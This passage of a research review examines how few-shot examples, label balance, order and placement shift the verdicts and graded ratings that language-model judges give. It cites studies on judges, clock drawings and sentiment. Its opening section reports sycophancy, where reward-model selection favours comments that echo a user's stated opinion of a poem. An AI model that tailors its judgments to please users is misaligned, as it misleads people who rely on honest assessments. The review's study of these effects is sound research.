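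Favourable ratings alone can't confirm that preference training causes the upward shift. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2023) reported a "positivity bias" when GPT-3.5 judged the personalities of 155 Czech writers from their letters. They tested only that model, so they couldn't compare it with a version without preference training.

The best evidence for a link concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had a model comment on 300 poems after the user said they liked or disliked each one. The model wrote up to 32 comments, and a reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences selected the best. The more comments the reward model had to choose from, the more closely the selected one followed the user's opinion. Penalising the reward model for sycophancy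 reduced this effect.

So preference data can reward agreement, which is different from leniency. A sycophantic model would be harsher about a poem that the user dislikes, and most rating prompts don't include the user's opinion. The experiment also measured the tone of written comments, not grades, and it selected among a model's responses without training the model on them.

Other results count against a simple version of the hypothesis. The essay graders in the previous section had presumably all gone through preference training, yet nearly all of them scored too low. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that each of their ten models tended to rate either too high or too low, in the same direction for sentiment and toxicity. Since a high toxicity score is unfavourable, a model that rates both too high seems to lean toward higher numbers rather than favourable judgments, though these tendencies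 were small.

A direct test would compare the same model before and after preference training. The closest study is *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024), which compared base models, trained only to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions on 279 classification tasks. Tuning had mixed effects on label bias when the prompt contained at most two examples. Accuracy varied less between classes, but the average probabilities that the models gave to the labels were often further from equal.

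That comparison doesn't settle the question for ordinal ratings. Most of the tasks were unrelated to leniency, neither measure shows whether errors were too high or too low, and tuning involves more than preference training (the Llama 2 chat models, for instance, were also trained on a large collection of worked tasks). No known study isolates preference training as a cause of lenient ordinal ratings. Such a study would need to test one model just before and just after that stage, using the same items and prompt. Base models often don't follow rating instructions, so the prompt might need scored examples, but those examples can themselves shift the ratings.

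## How example labels move yes-or-no verdicts

Adding scored examples to a prompt can shift a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the item it is rating. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed this with versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In one experiment, the smallest version was given a prompt containing four film-review snippets, each labelled positive or negative, and labelled a balanced set of other snippets.

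The model favoured whichever label was more common among the examples, a tendency that Zhao and colleagues call majority label bias. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, and this recency bias was sometimes the stronger of the two. After three positive examples and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the snippets negative. Reversing the order of the two examples in another prompt lowered its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, which is close to guessing.

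The biases had mostly moved the point at which the model switched labels, and it could often still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. With one prompt, it labelled many negative reviews positive because it gave them a positive probability above 50%. Raising the cut-off to 68% would have made it 94% accurate.

Zhao and colleagues measured this shift with the "N/A" test for a label prior. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive instead of 50%. They also used this figure to correct the model's probabilities, a method called contextual calibration. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that the test can fail when a model compares two texts, because "N/A" in both places looks like a match. The test might fail in the same way for a judge that compares an answer with a reference.

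### Wrong labels can still help

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in few-shot examples with random ones. It tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 datasets, normally with 16 examples. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, and by 2.6 points on average for classification tasks. These drops are smaller than might be expected if the models copied labels from the prompt.

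Other changes lowered scores more. Models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points when the labels were unrelated English words, and most of the set-ups lost 3 to 16 points when the example texts came from an unrelated source. Examples therefore seem to help largely by showing which answers are allowed, what the texts look like and how to format a reply.

Correct labels still mattered on some data. In the most extreme case, the model GPT-J lost nearly 14 points without them on sentences from financial news. Min and colleagues also cite later work in which reversing the labels substantially lowered performance. They didn't set out to vary how many examples had each label, but random labels drawn in the dataset's own proportions did less harm than random labels drawn with equal probability.

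These results suggest that a model may learn little from examples meant to show it where "neutral" ends and "positive" begins, while the number and order of the labels still shift its answers.

### A judge with mostly "Yes" examples

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the balance of labels among a prompt's examples affects a model that judges other models' work. A small video model answered questions about short clips. Llama 3.1 8B then compared each answer with the correct one and accepted it ("Yes") or rejected it ("No"). The judge's prompt contained four examples, of which one, two or three had the verdict "Yes".

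Ahmad and colleagues checked 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. The answers stayed identical across the prompts, so only the judge's examples could change its verdicts. Two people also judged every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. They accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers. The judge's results were:

| "Yes" examples | NExT-QA accepted | False accepts / false rejects | MSVD-QA accepted | False accepts / false rejects |
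|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 50%, set A | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 50%, set B | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 75% | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |

The judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate with one or two "Yes" examples, but with three it was 29.5 points too high on NExT-QA and 19.5 points too high on MSVD-QA. With three "Yes" examples, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 NExT-QA answers that people had rejected (76%), compared with 38% to 46% with the other example sets.

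The problem would not have shown up in accuracy. On NExT-QA, the judge agreed with the human verdict 63.5% of the time with mostly "Yes" examples and 59% to 68.5% with the other example sets. So even with balanced examples, many verdicts were wrong, and the total was good because the errors cancelled out.

The study tested only one small judge, with one example set of mostly "Yes" labels and one of mostly "No". The "Yes"-heavy set also had more questions about the order of events and fewer about causes. Ahmad and colleagues think this difference is unlikely to explain the result, partly because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between kinds of question. But that figure is for the questions being judged and doesn't show how much the questions in the examples can influence a judge. Recency could also have contributed, because sets with different numbers of "Yes" labels can't have the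 same sequence of labels.

Acceptance can vary widely with the choice of examples, even without a deliberate skew. With a single example in the prompt, acceptance on the full NExT-QA test varied by 18.14 points across five draws, from 53.06% to 71.20%. The highest rate was 16 points above the rate with no examples, but the average gain was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance. Some of this variation may come from the video model, which also received the example in these runs.

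The four-example results varied less. Apart from the "Yes"-heavy set, which reached 82%, the sets were within 4.24 points of one another on the same test. Ordinary variation between draws is therefore unlikely to explain the jump, though something about that set other than its "Yes" labels could have caused it.

### The proposed mechanism in log-odds

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward "Yes", and that the examples add to this lean or work against it. Log-odds make the idea easier to follow. Zero means that "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, and a positive number favours "Yes":

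$$\log \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = e + b + d$$

Here $e$ is the evidence from the answer being judged, $b$ is the built-in lean and $d$ is the push from the examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lean is +0.5:

| Evidence | No push | Push of +1 | Push of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −0.7, "No" | +0.3, "Yes" | −1.7, "No" |
| +1.2 | +1.7, "Yes" | +2.7, "Yes" | +0.7, "Yes" |

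The push toward "Yes" flips the verdict on the poor answer. The equal push toward "No" flips neither verdict, but it lowers the probability of "Yes" for the good answer from 85% to 67%. Without the built-in lean, neither push would flip either verdict. A lean of this size is realistic, at least for an old model. GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, which corresponds to log-odds of about +0.5.

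However, a lean alone doesn't make the effect one-sided. In this example, the judge accepts any answer whose evidence is above −0.5. A push of +1 lowers that threshold to −1.5, and a push of −1 raises it to +0.5, so each push flips the verdict on every answer within a range one unit wide. The +1 push raises acceptance more than the −1 push lowers it only if more answers lie in the lower range than in the upper one.

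On NExT-QA, the imbalance would have to be extreme. Going from balanced to mostly "Yes" examples added at least 61 acceptances out of 200, while going from balanced to mostly "No" examples removed none overall. This could happen if the evidence was usually well away from zero, as it is for both answers in the table. Alternatively, the mostly "No" examples may have pushed the judge less strongly than the mostly "Yes" examples did. Ahmad and colleagues didn't record the judge's scores, so they couldn't test either explanation.

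The evidence for a built-in lean toward "Yes" is also weak. With balanced examples, the judge's acceptance rate averaged half a percentage point below the human rate. Its error rates do suggest a mild lean, since it accepted 38% to 48% of the bad answers and rejected 21% to 37% of the good ones.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, measured how example outcomes shift a model's log-odds. Qwen3 8B read cancer patients' hospital discharge summaries and predicted whether they would die within 90 days. Some prompts also included the summaries and outcomes of five other patients. Even when the researchers chose those five at random, the model gave higher odds of death if more of them had died. Randomly chosen patients provide no information about the patient in question, so this is good evidence that the displayed outcomes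 moved the answer.

The outcomes of the five example patients had a standardised weight of 0.43 when those patients resembled the one being assessed, compared with 0.17 when they were chosen at random. The model's original reading of the patient's summary had a standardised weight of only 0.55, where 1 would mean that the examples had left it intact. The simple sum above is therefore incomplete, because examples can also weaken the influence of the item itself.

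Most patients survived, so most examples showed survival. Without examples, the model predicted death for 36% of patients, although only 16% died. With examples, it predicted death for 18%, and its accuracy rose from 75.1% to about 83%. But it became worse at ranking patients by risk. The chance that it gave a higher risk score to a patient who died than to one who survived fell from 85.8% to 81.8% when the examples were similar patients, and to 80.9% when they were random ones. The much longer prompts may account for some of this decline.

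### Balanced examples can push too

Ahmad and colleagues recommend using equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" examples. This worked for Llama 3.1 8B in their study, but the same model responded differently to balanced examples on another task. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked it to detect Turkish phrases in which the verb loses its literal meaning, such as "give inspiration" but not "give a pen". Of the 147 sentences, 49 contained such a phrase.

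Without examples, Llama answered "yes" for only three sentences, all wrongly, and missed all 49 real cases. Karakaş and Şimşek then added one positive and one negative example for each verb pattern. Llama now missed only 6 cases but made 61 false detections, so it answered "yes" for 104 sentences, more than twice the correct number. A richer balanced prompt reduced Llama's false detections to 43. With the same one-pair prompt, Qwen 2.5 14B made only 2 false detections but missed 25 cases, so it answered "yes" for 26 sentences, about half the correct number.

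Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) also found in *UDHRBench* that the direction of the shift depends on the model. They had four models judge whether chatbot responses were consistent with human rights. Adding two acceptable and two unacceptable responses to the prompt made Fanar, a Qatari model, stricter, and the share of violations it missed fell from 74% to 55%. Its safety filter blocked some requests, so the two figures cover slightly different sets of responses. The other three models became a little more lenient. For example, the number of acceptable responses that GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged fell from 252 to 215, while the number of violations it missed rose from 112 to 129.

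The four judges also classified 711 borderline responses as acceptable or unacceptable. Examples moved three judges closer to an even split, but increased Grok 4.1 Fast's lean towards "acceptable" from 5.8 to 17.3 percentage points. Balanced examples therefore don't reliably make a judge neutral.

### GPT-5.4 on a legal test

These effects also occur in large, recent models. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested GPT-5.4 on LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks whose own prompts include five or six examples. One task asks whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. With the examples, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time and was right on 83 of 154 clauses (53.9%). Without them, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and was right on 143 (92.9%).

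Removing the examples replaced a very large bias toward "yes" with a small bias toward "no". With the examples, the model almost never answered "no", so nearly all of its 83 correct answers must have been "yes". The correct answer was therefore "yes" for about 80 clauses. Without the examples, the model answered "yes" only 70 times, so nearly all of its 11 errors must have been clauses that it wrongly rejected.

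It isn't clear what in the prompt caused the bias. Simpson and colleagues blame the format, but they don't report how many examples had each label, so majority label bias is possible but unconfirmed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 classified 148 and 149 of the clauses correctly with the same kind of prompt, so the examples alone don't explain the bias. GPT-5.4 showed a similar bias on four other classification tasks, but Simpson and colleagues didn't retest those. The paper comes from Aethis, which develops a competing rule engine, but the retest improved GPT-5.4's score, so a wish to make the engine look good is unlikely to explain the result.

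### Learning styles

Examples can affect the same model differently for different pairs of labels. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to infer 153 students' learning preferences from their conversations with a chatbot. The reference labels came from a questionnaire. In one condition, the prompt also included 60 labelled conversations from other students.

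The confusion matrices show how often each model chose the first label in each pair:

| Label pair | Questionnaire | GPT-4o, without / with examples | Gemini, without / with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing or intuitive | 75% | 81% / 99% | 92% / 93% |
| Sequential or global | 64% | 86% / 88% | 92% / 82% |
| Active or reflective | 52% | 20% / 64% | 97% / 90% |

Examples strengthened GPT-4o's bias toward "sensing", so the number of intuitive students it identified fell from 11 of 39 to none. They also reversed its bias toward "reflective". On the sequential-global pair, its bias barely changed, but its accuracy fell from 67% to 57%. For Gemini, examples weakened two strong biases but did not remove them.

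Most of the students were sensing learners, and the examples came from the same group, so majority label bias might explain GPT-4o's shift toward "sensing". It doesn't explain the change from "reflective" to "active" well, because those labels were almost evenly split. Zamanifard and colleagues didn't vary the label proportions, so the study can't show what caused the shifts.

The conversations may also have contained little useful evidence. Average recall across the two classes of each pair was between 46% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%. In the log-odds example, this corresponds to evidence near zero, where a modest existing preference or a modest effect from the examples decides the answer. Neither label in a pair is more favourable than the other, so the study shows how examples change class preferences, but not whether they make a model lenient.

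### From two classes to a graded scale

A yes-or-no verdict changes only when the log-odds cross a threshold, so the push of −1 in the worked example left the good answer's verdict unchanged. On a scale from 1 to 10, a similar push might turn an 8 into a 7. Ahmad and colleagues found no downward effect within the range they tested, but they used only two classes, and a graded scale could show an effect too small to move an answer from one class to the other.

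A five-point scale also has four boundaries, and examples may not move them all in the same direction. If many of the examples are labeled 3, a model might give 3s to both poor and excellent items. This bias, called central tendency, can't occur with only two classes. Balancing the examples is also harder, because four examples can't cover five grades, and their order may still matter. Ahmad and colleagues note that they haven't tested graded scales.

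Raad and colleagues collected ratings from 1 (fully aligned with human rights) to 9 (fully misaligned) alongside the two-class verdicts. Grok's and Gemini's ratings clustered at 1 and Fanar's at 3 without examples, but were more spread out with them. The human annotators hadn't used the nine-point scale, so it isn't clear whether the new ratings were more accurate.

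## Few-shot examples on graded scales

Unlike Raad and colleagues' nine-point ratings, the grades in several other studies can be checked against reference labels, both with and without examples in the prompt. In most of these studies, examples brought the ratings somewhat closer to the labels. Examples did much less to correct overly high ratings of poor items, and one small model became less accurate as the number of examples grew.

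### What better accuracy on one grade can mean

Examples can clarify the boundary between two grades, so that the model confuses them less often. They can also change how often the model uses a grade without helping it tell items apart. Or they can make an item's grade depend on which examples the prompt contains and in what order.

Suppose a model grades 100 essays that deserve a 4 and 100 that deserve a 5, and gives every essay one of those two grades. The figures are invented:

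| | 4s wrongly given a 5 | 5s correctly given a 5 | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| Examples clarify the boundary | 10 | 60 | 150 |
| Examples lead to more 5s | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Examples make ratings unstable | About 20, but which ones varies | About 40, but which ones varies | About 120 |

Few-shot examples can raise accuracy on the 5s from 40% to 60% either by clarifying the boundary or simply by making the model give more 5s. A study that reports only this accuracy can't show which happened.

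Using a grade more often can still be an improvement. Without examples, this model gives 60 essays a 5 when 100 deserve one, so its ratings are too low on average. With examples, it gives exactly 100 essays a 5, which removes the downward bias, but it grades no more essays correctly. That would be enough for someone who needs only the average grade, but not for students, who need their own grades to be right.

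### Clock drawings

The best evidence comes from *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, which tested models on the clock-drawing test. Patients draw a clock showing 11:10, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The test set had 597 drawings, 100 for each score except 0, for which only 97 were available. Both prompts contained the same rubric, and the few-shot prompt added 30 scored drawings, five for each score. The results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, were:

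| Measure | Without examples | With 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Within one point of the reference label | 92% | 94% |
| Accuracy on true 5s | 22% | 52% |
| Accuracy on true 0s | 35% | 41% |

The overall improvement is fairly large. For comparison, a vision model the researchers trained on tens of thousands of scored drawings had a mean absolute error of 0.52.

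The examples reduced central tendency (rating too close to the middle of the scale), not a uniform upward shift. Without examples, GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. A uniform upward shift would have left the best drawings at 5.

Errors on a true 0 or 5 can only go toward the middle, so these two counts don't prove central tendency on their own. Errors between neighbouring scores are more informative. GPT-5 raised 57 true 0s to 1 but lowered only 2 true 1s to 0, and it lowered 60 true 5s to 4 but raised only 26 true 4s to 5. If it had only had trouble telling neighbouring scores apart, the numbers in each pair would have been closer. But some of the pull toward the middle seems to come with the task, since the trained vision model also made errors in that direction on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5.

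Examples helped far more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. With examples, GPT-5 scored 30 more of the true 5s correctly, which is too many to put down to chance. It still rated 57 of the 97 drawings with a true score of 0 too high, down from 63 without examples, and that difference could easily be chance. The result for the true 0s bears most directly on positive-prediction bias, and it suggests that examples do little to correct it.

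The study doesn't explain the difference between the two ends of the scale. The reason may be that accurate clocks look much alike, so five examples can represent them, whereas drawings can be unrecognisable as clocks in many ways.

It is also unclear how far the examples clarified the boundary between 4 and 5. Without them, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the true 4s and 22 of the true 5s, so a true 5 was no more likely to get a 5 than a true 4 was. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* takes this as a sign that the model can recognise a top drawing but avoids the top score. The pattern looks at least as much like class collapse, where the model cannot separate 4s from 5s as the human raters did.

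The fall in total error suggests that the examples did more than turn 4s into 5s. A drop of 0.11 in mean absolute error over 597 drawings is about 66 points of total error. The 36 additional correct scores at the two ends of the scale would account for a little over half of that if most of those drawings had been one point off. The rest probably came from better scores elsewhere. A model that only gave more 5s would have made more errors on drawings whose true score was 4.

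GPT-5 wasn't the only model to show this pattern. Without examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 items whose true score was 5. With examples, both Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 still gave scores closer to the middle of the scale than the true scores were.

### Viewers' reactions to short videos

Examples also reduced central tendency in a study of video ratings, but they had less effect on a downward shift. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 673 people rate how emotional, dramatic and novel short Instagram videos were, using 17 scales from 1 to 7. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni, then predicted each person's ratings from the video and a profile of the viewer. Unlike in ordinary grading, the right answer is what one particular person felt.

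Without examples, the models made different errors. Gemini rated too low, averaging 2.66 compared with 3.51 for the human viewers. Qwen averaged about 3.9, close to the scale's midpoint of 4, and its ratings varied much less than people's (standard deviation 0.82 versus 1.43).

The few-shot prompt added three videos, each with one viewer's ratings. Agreement with the human ratings rose from 0.14 to 0.23 for Gemini and from 0.14 to 0.19 for Qwen, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The viewers' agreement with one another was only 0.29. Examples made the models' ratings less concentrated around the middle, but the downward shift was hard to remove, and asking the models to reason step by step made it worse.

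Qwen's narrow range may not have been much of an error. If agreement between viewers is 0.29, very roughly 29% of the variance in their ratings comes from something they share, such as the video. Predictions that captured only that part would have a standard deviation of about 0.77 (1.43 × √0.29), close to Qwen's 0.82. When ratings are hard to predict, sensible predictions stay near the average. A wider spread is better only if the predictions move toward viewers' actual ratings, and the rise in agreement suggests that some of them did.

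The choice of examples may explain why the downward shift persisted. Shrestha and colleagues picked the three videos to differ in topic and length and the three viewers to differ in background, but they didn't pick the examples to cover the rating scale. The clock prompt, by contrast, included five drawings for every score. Examples from three viewers who happened to give low ratings would not correct a model that rates too low. The study didn't compare different sets of examples, so this explanation is a guess.

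### Chatbot answers that the model rated too high

Neither of those studies began with a clear upward shift. The clearest one on a graded scale comes from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, which presents software for grading text with language models. They tested it on 100 invented chatbot conversations, each with reference labels on six criteria. Gemini 3 Flash produced this confusion matrix when it judged how satisfied a user would be:

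| Reference label | Predicted very dissatisfied | Predicted somewhat dissatisfied | Predicted somewhat satisfied | Predicted very satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dissatisfied | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Somewhat dissatisfied | 3 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 33 |
| Somewhat satisfied | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 28 |
| Very satisfied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Gemini predicted "very satisfied" 61 times, more than three times as often as that label appeared in the reference set. It gave the label to 27 of the 28 "somewhat satisfied" conversations and to 15 of the 33 "somewhat dissatisfied" ones. The pattern was nearly the same for helpfulness, with 64 top ratings compared with 20 in the reference labels. Gemini also overused the top label for naturalness and specificity. Unlike GPT-5 with the clocks, it did not avoid the top of the scale. It also recognised most of the worst conversations, so the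 upward bias mainly affected the middle grades.

The reference labels are a weak point, because a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels. A conversation meant to be "somewhat satisfying" might have turned out better than planned. But a second round of annotation on half the conversations agreed fairly well with the original satisfaction labels (a weighted kappa of 0.78), so bad labels are unlikely to explain errors on 27 of 28 conversations.

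These matrices come from a zero-shot prompt. They therefore show that the bias exists without examples, not that it survives them.

Rao and Callison-Burch did test examples in a separate set of runs, using 80 of the conversations for testing and drawing three examples per prompt from the other 20. Each figure below gives the result without examples, then with them:

| Model | Exact agreement, all six criteria | Within one grade, four graded criteria |
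|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.8% / 60.4% | 88.9% / 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 48.3% / 51.0% | 80.5% / 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% / 19.4% | 52.4% / 31.9% |

Examples helped the first two models slightly and made Llama much worse. Gemini's gain in exact agreement was about 3 decisions out of 480. Each set-up ran only once, so differences of this size could be random. With examples, Llama agreed with the reference labels no better than chance, so its drop shows little about how examples affect a judge that can do the task.

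The comparison also doesn't show whether the examples reduced the model's clear overuse of the top grade, because Rao and Callison-Burch report accuracy and agreement for these runs but not the direction of the errors. There were only three examples for four grades, so every prompt lacked an example of at least one grade.

### Examples mixed with longer instructions

Studies often add examples and better instructions to a prompt at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one caused any improvement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call two of their three prompts "in-context", a term that usually refers to examples. But the shorter of the two added more detailed instructions to the basic prompt as well as three or four examples, and the longer one extended both.

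The judges' stricter verdicts on exam answers with the longest prompt therefore can't be credited to the examples alone. Prompt length also had no significant effect on accuracy. Each judge wrongly accepted roughly 17 answers and wrongly rejected 4 with the basic prompt, compared with 11 wrongly accepted and 10 wrongly rejected with the longest, so the judges mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other.

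For toxicity, agreement with the human ratings was 0.910 with the basic prompt, 0.916 with the shorter in-context prompt, which introduced examples, and 0.941 with the longer one, which described each score. The descriptions may have helped more than the examples, but the longer prompt also had more examples, so this isn't a clean comparison.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose examples on which annotators had largely agreed and whose average ratings fell near the anchor points of the scale. Such examples show what a typical 1 or 7 looks like but do little to show where a 4 ends and a 5 begins, which is the information needed to correct a bias between neighbouring grades.

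*Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison, though with only two classes. ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 4o labelled 1,000 app reviews as helpful or useless to the app's developer. Each model used two prompts, one written for crowd workers and one for ChatGPT, each with and without examples. The models tended to label too many reviews helpful, which is a positive-prediction bias.

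The statistical test found no significant effect of examples. The odds of a correct label without examples were 0.90 times the odds with them (p = .26). However, the test also included interactions between the model, the prompt and the examples, and in such an analysis the main odds ratio usually describes one baseline combination of model and prompt, not the average. The published counts suggest that the baseline was ChatGPT 4 with the prompt written for it. The odds ratio calculated from those counts is 0.93 for this combination and 0.66 to 0.89 for the other three.

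Adding up the four combinations shows a shift:

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Useless reviews labelled helpful | 47.6% | 37.1% |
| Helpful reviews labelled useless | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.7% | 75.1% |

With examples, the models labelled fewer useless reviews as helpful in all four combinations. The examples therefore reduced the positive-prediction bias, but much of it remained. The models also wrongly labelled reviews "useless" slightly more often, which is consistent with the examples having made them more likely to give that answer in general. The change was a net improvement because the models had used the "useless" label too rarely. It would have made the ratings worse for a model that already overused the label.

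Groen and colleagues found no significant effect of examples in two further tasks, judging whether single sentences were relevant to developers and sorting sentences into seven topics. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, likewise report minimal gains from examples when four models from 2024 or earlier answered questions about the risk of bias in clinical trials. Those models leaned toward unfavourable answers and "no information", so weak results from examples aren't limited to lenient models.

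### The order, placement and number of examples

Even when examples improve average accuracy, they can make some individual ratings worse. Rao and Callison-Burch also had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether students' chemistry answers met each criterion on a marking scheme. Five examples raised its accuracy on 819 decisions from 78.0% to 80.7%. With the examples, 54 decisions went from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. Some of these decisions would probably have changed between two runs of the same prompt.

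Ordinal scales get a more systematic test from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*. Ten recent models labelled 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Every prompt contained the same 25 examples, five for each grade. In one test the researchers changed only the order of the examples, for instance by grouping them from most negative to most positive. In another, they moved all or half of the examples to after the sentence that the model had to rate. The table shows how many sentences received a different label in at least one of the arrangements:

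| Model | Different order | Different placement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.0% | 19.0% |

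For most of these models, changing only the order of the examples changed the label of roughly one sentence in five or more. For some, the placement of the examples mattered even more. Putting them all after the sentence being rated lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 percentage points, though few people would write a prompt that way.

These percentages overstate what a typical user would see, because a sentence counts as changed if any one of several arrangements changed its label. They also include changes that corrected an error. A few of the changes may have been random. Wang and colleagues used the most predictable setting for this test and attributed every change to the arrangement, but commercial models can give different answers to identical prompts even at that setting. At a more random setting, repeating the same prompt changed between 0% and 16% of the labels, depending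 on the model.

The study also varied the number of examples, but only with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and not with the ten models in the table. These results are averages over five datasets, of which two have five classes, one has three and two have only two:

| Examples per class | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Labels that changed when examples in random order were sorted from low to high |
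|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.7% | 0.40 | Not applicable |
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.42 | 14.0% |
| 3 | 56.4% | 0.45 | 22.1% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 0.47 | 30.8% |

The zero-shot prompt beat the prompt with five examples per class by 7.1 percentage points. As the number of examples increased, the model became less accurate and its labels depended more on the order of the examples. However, examples made the labels less sensitive to how the scale was numbered. When Wang and colleagues reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant the most positive grade, 12.7% of the labels changed with five examples per class, compared with 19.6% without any. The examples presumably helped clarify what each number meant.

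Qwen was more accurate without examples, but the same can't be assumed of other models. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt with no examples and three other changes, each of which had raised Qwen's accuracy when tested separately. Compared with the standard prompt, which had five examples per class, this prompt raised Qwen's accuracy from 55.6% to 60.4% but lowered the accuracy of the three other small models tested: Gemma 3 12B fell from 67.0% to 58.1%, Granite 4 8B from 64.7% to 50.8% and Ministral 3 8B from 56.5% to 53.3%. The other changes may have caused some of that loss.

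The study also does not show whether examples made ratings more or less favourable. It reports accuracy, average error and how often labels changed, but not the direction of the errors, and a model could change a quarter of its labels while keeping the same upward bias.

Longer scales seem more sensitive to the order of the examples. When Wang and colleagues merged five sentiment grades into three, the share of Qwen's labels that changed when the examples were sorted fell by 32 percentage points. This fits the idea that each additional boundary is another point where the examples can shift an item from one grade to the next. It also means that a model's stability as a yes-or-no judge is a poor guide to its stability on a five-point scale.

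Averaging the grades from two runs, with the examples in opposite orders, avoids an arbitrary choice of order. For Qwen, this left accuracy almost unchanged (0.4 points lower).

In another method, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen one labelled passage for each grade and asked which was closest in sentiment to the new text. They repeated this with five sets of passages and took the most common answer. Accuracy stayed within a point of the standard prompt's, and the share of labels that changed when the numbering was reversed was 18.1 percentage points lower. Voting over five answers probably accounts for part of that stability. The method needs ten model calls per item, because each set is shown with both numberings. A related approach asked whether the new text was more or less positive than each example in turn. It needed 50 calls per item on a five-point scale and lowered accuracy by 8.9 points.

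### What a fair test must hold fixed

A fair test of few-shot examples must change only the examples and keep the model version, items, rubric, scale and instruction wording the same. The clock study did this. It also tested a change in wording alone. When the researchers removed the medical terms from the zero-shot prompt, GPT-5's accuracy on true 5s fell from 22% to 5%. If a study adds examples and rewrites the instructions at the same time, researchers could easily attribute an effect of that size to the examples.

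Comparing one prompt with examples to one without still doesn't show why the ratings changed. Four prompts would do better:

- **No examples:** only the instructions and rubric.
- **Correct labels:** the same prompt with scored examples, equally many for each grade.
- **Shuffled labels:** the same examples in the same order, with their grades randomly exchanged.
- **Skewed labels:** correctly scored examples, but mostly from the top of the scale in one version and mostly from the bottom in another.

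If correct and shuffled labels produce similar ratings, the model has learned little from the examples about the boundaries between grades. Any gain over the prompt without examples must then come from something else, such as the format or the kind of text shown. Min and colleagues found that random labels often do little harm on ordinary classification tasks, so similar ratings are quite possible here. If the skewed prompts pull ratings toward the grades they contain, as three "Yes" examples did with Ahmad and colleagues' judge, the mix of labels also affects the ratings.

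The mix of grades in the test set also matters. The clock study had equal numbers of examples for each score and almost equal numbers of test drawings, so a model that had only learned to use all six scores equally often would have done well. A researcher could rule this out by keeping the balanced examples and testing the model on items whose grades are unevenly distributed, as they usually are in practice.

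Researchers should test each prompt with several sets of examples in several orders, because a single set may be unusually good or bad. They should also run identical prompts more than once to measure how much the ratings vary between runs. The clock study used one set of 30 examples, and Autorubric ran each set-up once. Wang and colleagues did better by using three sets when they varied the number of examples, but they tested only one model that way.

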